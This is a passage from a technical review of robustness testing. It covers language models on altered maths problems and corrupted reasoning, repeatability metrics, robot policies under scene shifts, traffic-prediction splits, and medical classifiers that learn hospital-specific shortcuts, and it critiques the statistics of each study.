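| Qwen3.5 | 057f8a | New names | 60% | 20% |
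| GPT-5.2 | 480182 | Rewording | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 | 057f8a | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 349493 | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 sometimes failed one reworded problem, the triangle problem. Because Štefánik and colleagues selected these cases to show that their templates can mislead strong models, the table is evidence that fragility exists in models of this strength, but not of how common it is. Four of the nine rows come from one model on one problem.

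The smaller drops may also be partly chance. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per version. If so, GPT-5.2 went from ten correct answers to six, and a difference at least that large would arise about 9% of the time with no real effect. For a fall from six to three, the probability is 37%. Picking the largest of many comparisons makes chance a still more plausible explanation. A fall from ten to one is far too large to be chance, but both examples of it are problems with a missing premise. The missing premise changes the right response, so these are failures to notice that the problem is unsolvable rather than sensitivity to an irrelevant detail.

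### Can internal signals identify fragile answers?

The challenge tests whether examining a model's internal workings can reveal that a correct answer is fragile. An entrant's program receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change. The program must predict "not robust" if the model fails on most of the changed versions and "robust" otherwise. The program may use the model's weights, internal activations and the probabilities the model assigns to words.

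A good method would help when nobody can write templates for the problems a model will face. It could also show whether interpretability methods find mechanisms that matter beyond one hand-picked example.

Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods of predicting robustness on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. A classifier that used the model's activations at the last word of the problem was up to 58.4% accurate. One that used signs of the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning reached 69.2%. Guessing would score 50%. The reported margins are ±7.5 and ±10.1 points, so the first result is only weakly better than guessing. Both results are the best of several variants, and picking the best tends to overstate accuracy.

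The confidence signal may only measure difficulty. A model that barely solves a problem is likely to be less confident and more likely to fail on a changed version. To show that a method detects brittle reasoning in particular, an entrant would have to predict these failures better than a baseline that uses only how often the model solves the unchanged problem.

The organisers plan to leave out borderline cases, such as problems that the model solves only on some attempts. This makes the labels more reliable but the task easier than auditing a model in use. The planned test set has about 240 items, but they come from only 30 problems, so its results will be less precise than results from 240 separate problems. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

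### Errors inserted into the reasoning

An evaluator can also leave the question alone and change the reasoning that follows it. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models altered beginnings of worked solutions to GSM8K problems and asked them to finish the solutions. Each model also received the correct beginnings for comparison. The study tested each type of change on 100 problems.

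| Change to the partial solution | Average drop, 13 models (points) | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | 18.0 | 58 | 7 |
| Different units | 8.6 | 33 | 8 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |

In one problem, the partial solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini used the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Given a similar error, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and recalculated. Wrong equations did not reduce the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash.

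Larger models mostly resisted wrong equations better, but the estimated relation to size is rough because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the closed models. Their significance marks are also puzzling. Llama 3.1 8B's drop from 96% to 61% is not marked as significant, though it is about seven standard errors by the usual formula, while a 6-point drop for Ministral 3B is marked.

A model's score may drop here even when it notices the error. The task is to complete a given solution, and the model may continue from a false step because the prompt presents it as settled. The results on units are the least clear, and Aravindan and Kejriwal urge caution about them. If a question asks "How long will it take?", 10,800 seconds is as correct as 180 minutes.

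The tiny effect of irrelevant remarks may not show progress since GSM-Symbolic, because the tests differ. In the researchers' example of the newer test, the remarks pad a solution that already contains the final answer. GSM-Symbolic puts the irrelevant clause in the question, where it can change what the model calculates.

In 2025, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", and language models' accuracy fell. A model that had learned to associate certain symptoms with a diagnosis could no longer pick that diagnosis. But the new questions are also more demanding, because the model has to reject every remaining option instead of recognising one good one. Doctors might find them harder too, so their scores on both versions would be the natural comparison.

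### Repeated runs as a control

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers every problem correctly on 80% of runs, whatever the wording. An evaluator runs it once on the original problems, keeps the ones it got right, rewords them, and runs it again. On average, the model will get 20% of the reworded problems wrong, even though the rewording has no effect.

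Running the unchanged problems a second time shows how many right answers turn wrong without any rewording. If 20% turn wrong on the rerun and 30% turn wrong on the reworded problems, the rewording accounts for about 10 points. Running each version several times gives a more precise estimate, and pairing each problem with its reworded version reduces the sampling error, as it does for images.

GSM-Symbolic always took the model's most probable next word, so repeating a question produces almost no variation. But when two words are nearly tied, a trivial edit to the question can still change which one the model picks. The versions with new names are therefore a better control than repeated runs. An effect of new numbers is convincing to the extent that it exceeds the effect of new names.

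Two scores describe repeatability. If $p_i$ is the chance that a model answers prompt $i$ correctly on one run, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb E_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\mathbb E_i\big[p_i^k\big]$$

Pass@$k$ is the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ runs, and pass$^k$ is the chance that all $k$ are right. If model A is right 98% of the time on every prompt, while model B is always right on 98% of prompts and always wrong on the rest, both have an average accuracy of 98%. Over four independent runs, A has a pass$^4$ of 92.2% and B has one of 98%.

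The prompts can be grouped into families of four variants, with each variant asked once. If B's bad prompts are scattered at random, both models get a whole family right 92.2% of the time, even though A's failures are random and B's depend entirely on the wording.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's test of simple questions, evaluated 18 models on 544 prompts written in families of four. One prompt asks how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on the family version of pass⁴, which requires consistent success across both repeated runs and variants. All five scored 100% on the family version of pass@4.

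*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the test, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Astra fell short on about one family of question variants in thirteen. Rojas describes the exam as asking the same question repeatedly and wrongly concludes that Astra fails about one easy question in thirteen. Astra could fall short on a family because of an unlucky run or a difficult variant, and telling these apart requires the results of repeated runs of each prompt.

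The exam also overstates how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, so the overall score is not a good guide to repeatability on written problems.

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Some of that progress may come from how the questions were selected. Like ImageNet-A, the exam was built from certain models' failures, which favours later models that make different mistakes.

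## Robots, traffic prediction and medical systems

A robot's movements affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next. If the gripper closes too far to the left, it may knock over a bottle, and the next camera image will show a fallen bottle, which may never have appeared in the training data. Evaluators therefore score a robot on whether it completes a whole task, called an episode.

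A small drop in accuracy per decision can cause a large drop in success per episode. Suppose a robot makes 22 decisions and a single mistake ruins the task. If each decision is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot succeeds in $0.99^{22}\approx 80\%$ of episodes. If a shift lowers the accuracy of each decision to 95%, it succeeds in only 32%. Real robots can sometimes recover from a mistake, but a mistake can also lead to an unfamiliar scene in which further mistakes are more likely.

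### Robots in altered scenes

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The programs that control the arm, called policies, are mostly vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny changes in where the objects start. A policy can therefore score over 90% by repeating what it did in training.

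In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven factors one at a time and tested ten models. The table gives the average drop and the success rates of two of the models.

| Factor changed | Average drop, ten models (points) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Sensor noise | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
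| Object layout | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

With a camera on the robot's wrist, the version of OpenVLA-OFT in the table succeeded in 59.7% of episodes after a change of viewpoint, compared with only 16.8% for a version without one. Moving the external camera doesn't change the wrist camera's view.

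These drops are no longer typical of the best policies. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an average success rate of 87.8% over the seven factors, and 96.2% when the robot starts in a different pose.

### Signs of a memorised scene or motion

Zhou and colleagues examined how the robots failed. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" hardly changed the movement. When they moved the object, the arm still reached for the object's old position, and the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond a fairly small displacement.

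The "xxx" test is weak evidence, because a meaningless instruction has no correct response. If that scene always came with the same task in training, carrying out the task is a sensible default. In a better test, Fei and colleagues kept the scene but changed the instruction to name a different object in it, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The robot could have completed the new task, but success fell nearly to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

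Reaching for an object's old position also suggests memorisation, but a policy that learned to locate objects only within a small area might make the same error. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor to LIBERO-PRO, describes the same failures and cautions that they don't by themselves prove memorisation.

Fei and colleagues go further and conclude that models tend to ignore instructions completely. For example, OpenVLA-OFT's performance on one group of tasks hardly changed when they left the instruction blank. However, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, found that adding distracting text to the instruction reduced the same model's success almost to zero. The text evidently affects the model's movements, even if the model makes little use of the part that names the goal.

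### Changes during an episode

The LIBERO-Pro2.0 benchmark has 22 static shifts, which are in place before an episode starts, and 20 runtime interventions, which happen at a chosen stage of the task. A static shift might be a moved camera or a fixed delay in the controls. In a runtime intervention, the target may move just as the gripper approaches it. Together, the changes cover the arrangement of the task's objects, the surroundings, the camera images, the execution of movements, the robot's own state and the wording of the instruction. The goal and the test for success stay the same.

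The researchers tested 17 policies on eight tasks. They included world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will develop. Here are some of the success rates:

| Policy | Unchanged tasks | Static shifts | Runtime interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
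| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

Across all 17 policies, the average drop was 32.1 points for static shifts and 26.5 for runtime interventions. The two lists contain different changes, so these averages don't show that runtime changes are easier to handle. When matching changes were compared, which timing was harder depended on the change. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the container had moved before the start and 29.2% when it moved during the task. For camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of episodes when the change came before the start and 60.8% when it came during the task, perhaps because the robot had already done part of the work by then.

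The averages also don't show that, with a fixed delay or a changed control rate, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded at most 5% of the time, while X-VLA reached 71.7% and LingBot-VA 86.7%.

Another of the benchmark's findings, on combined shifts, needs checking. Five policies each succeeded at least 69.6% of the time when a container's opening was tighter or when an object had a new colour, but all five fell to between 9% and 13% when both changed. The researchers take this as evidence that robustness to single shifts doesn't carry over to combinations. But the other two combinations that included the tighter opening gave almost the same scores. The combined scenes may have been impossible on seven of the eight tasks, which would limit success to about 12.5%.

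Pausing the robot after an intervention raised average success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five policies tested. With a pause, π0.5 scored exactly 93.1% under each of ten interventions, close to its 93.3% on unchanged tasks. Identical scores would be unlikely if the interventions were still having an effect, so the pause may have prevented or outlasted them.

A little fine-tuning helped π0.5 with some changes more than others. The researchers trained it on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks outside the test set, using five types of change. On the test tasks, its success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the way, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a miscalibrated camera.

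LIBERO-MOR tests seven models with 22 changes at three strengths each. Success rates fell from 79–97% on unchanged tasks to 40–63% on changed ones. Oddly, TBD-VLA lost about a third of its success rate under the mildest motion blur but hardly any more as the blur got stronger. Running the same code with the blur set to zero would show whether some of that loss comes from the test software.

### Predicting how road users will move

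Self-driving cars have to predict where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, build shifted tests for this task by re-splitting recorded traffic, much as other researchers re-split image collections. A characterisation function $c$ describes each scenario $s$, and a splitting function $f$ uses the description to decide whether the scenario is available for training or withheld:

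$$f(c(s))\in\{\text{seen},\text{unseen}\}$$

The evaluator can change either function without changing the other. Navarro and colleagues applied three versions to about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset:

- **Background agents:** $c$ counts the road users that people had judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour, and $f$ withholds the 15% of scenarios with the most. The test then deletes those road users, which ideally should not change the prediction.
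- **Safety relevance:** $c$ scores how much potential danger the car has to anticipate, and $f$ withholds the top 15%.
- **Road layout:** $c$ turns the map into a graph and summarises its structure. A clustering program groups similar maps, and $f$ withholds the most distinct groups, which are mostly simple, straight roads.

They trained four transformer models and a simple reference model that receives only the car's past path, without a map or other road users. Each model makes six predictions per scenario. The table shows how much farther the best predicted endpoint was from the true one in unseen scenarios than in seen ones.

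| Model | Random split | Background agents | Safety relevance | Road layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reference | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |
| AutoBot | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR (reduced size) | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |

The reference model helps to separate difficulty from sensitivity. Deleting other road users can't affect it, because it never receives them. Its 12.3% increase suggests that the withheld scenarios are harder even without the deletion, and that perhaps half of the other models' increase is unrelated to the deletion. On the withheld road layouts, the reference model improved while all four transformers got worse, which is better evidence that what the transformers had learned from maps and other road users didn't transfer.

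The increase in error is a poor guide to which model is safest. AutoBot's errors grew the most, but its predicted paths came too close to another road user least often. In the safety-relevant scenarios, this happened 3.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% to 7.8% for the other transformers. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

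These tests compare predictions with recorded traffic, so a bad prediction never changes what happens next. In a real car, it could cause unnecessary braking, and the driver behind would then react.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

A medical classifier can do well at one hospital by detecting signs of where or how an X-ray was taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used about 158,000 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University. In three of five comparisons, their networks did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside hospital than on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

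One network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana. AUC measures how well a network ranks X-rays with pneumonia above those without. Pneumonia was present in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore gives an AUC of 0.861 without any information about the lungs. Networks could also identify the hospital from the image almost perfectly.

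To test this explanation, the researchers varied how common pneumonia was in the training data from each hospital. When they made it ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model scored higher on new images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

Early COVID-19 datasets often took their positive and negative X-rays from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data and found that the AUC fell from 0.995 on images from the same sources to 0.70 on images from elsewhere. Heatmaps and generated images suggested that the networks used features outside the lungs, including the letters that mark left and right and the position of the patient's shoulders. Swapping the markers between positive and negative images changed the networks' outputs, which is stronger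 evidence than a heatmap that the networks used them.

A patient's shoulder position in an X-ray can give some information about illness, since very ill patients may be unable to stand. But a detector that relies on it could miss COVID-19 in patients who can stand.

### Medical systems in use

A medical system's output can also affect the outcome used to score it. Suppose an alarm correctly warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and doctors treat the patient early enough to prevent it. Evaluators may count the warning as a false alarm because the patient's record shows no sepsis.

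One widely used sepsis model did much worse in an independent evaluation than its developer had reported. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the developer's 0.76 to 0.83. At the alarm threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

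Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 463,000 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists who used AI software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The study also measured radiologists and software together, so it would not reveal a shortcut in the software if radiologists corrected the resulting errors.

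### Do shifted tests predict failures in use?

Very few studies compare performance on shifted tests with failures in use. The closest comparisons come from robot laboratories, where researchers predict the effect of a shift and then reproduce it with a physical robot.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predicted how often two robot policies that grasp objects would succeed under changed conditions. They used an image editor to add, for example, blue light or a person to photographs of the robot's workspace. A program compared each policy's internal representation of the edited photographs with its representations of training images. The predicted success rate was the share of edited photographs that did not look unusual by this measure.

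Researchers tested predictions of how often two robot policies would succeed under 12 changes, using more than 500 physical trials. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, and the average errors were 10 and 19 percentage points. With about 20 trials per change, chance alone could produce errors of roughly 10 points. One policy's success rate fell from about 65% to 10% when the table's height changed, but a person standing nearby made little difference. Collecting more training data under the three conditions with the worst predictions raised success in those conditions two- to sevenfold.

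*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, uses a video generator to predict whole robot episodes. For one policy, the generator correctly predicted that distracting toys would lower the success rate the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, although the predicted rates were too low. The generator also predicted the relative performance of five versions of the policy fairly well, except with unfamiliar objects, where all five did badly.

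Other studies ask whether simulated tests in general predict which policies will do best on physical robots, and their results conflict:

- *RoboLab* (2026) found the same order in simulation as in physical trials, but for only four policies. Four policies would match by chance one time in 24.
- *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.98 for picking up objects, with less certain results for opening and closing things.
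- The results for nine models in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) give a rank correlation of only 0.58 between simulated and physical success rates, and 0.18 for how far the robots got with their tasks. Eight of the nine succeeded in fewer than 5% of physical trials, so a few lucky episodes could change the order. The simulated and physical tests also covered different skills.

According to *RobotArena ∞* (2025), researchers rarely compare robot policies in matching simulated and real scenes because they would have to recreate the objects, textures and camera positions of each simulated scene in a real room. The paper's own comparison covered three policies on one task.

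Even the successful comparisons measured physical performance only in test trials. In ordinary use, failures also depend on which shifts occur and how often. If a changed table height ruins 85% of episodes but occurs once in a thousand, it causes fewer failures than a lighting change that ruins 5% of episodes and occurs every evening. A severity ranking therefore has to be combined with records of how often each shift occurs, which none of these robot studies collected.
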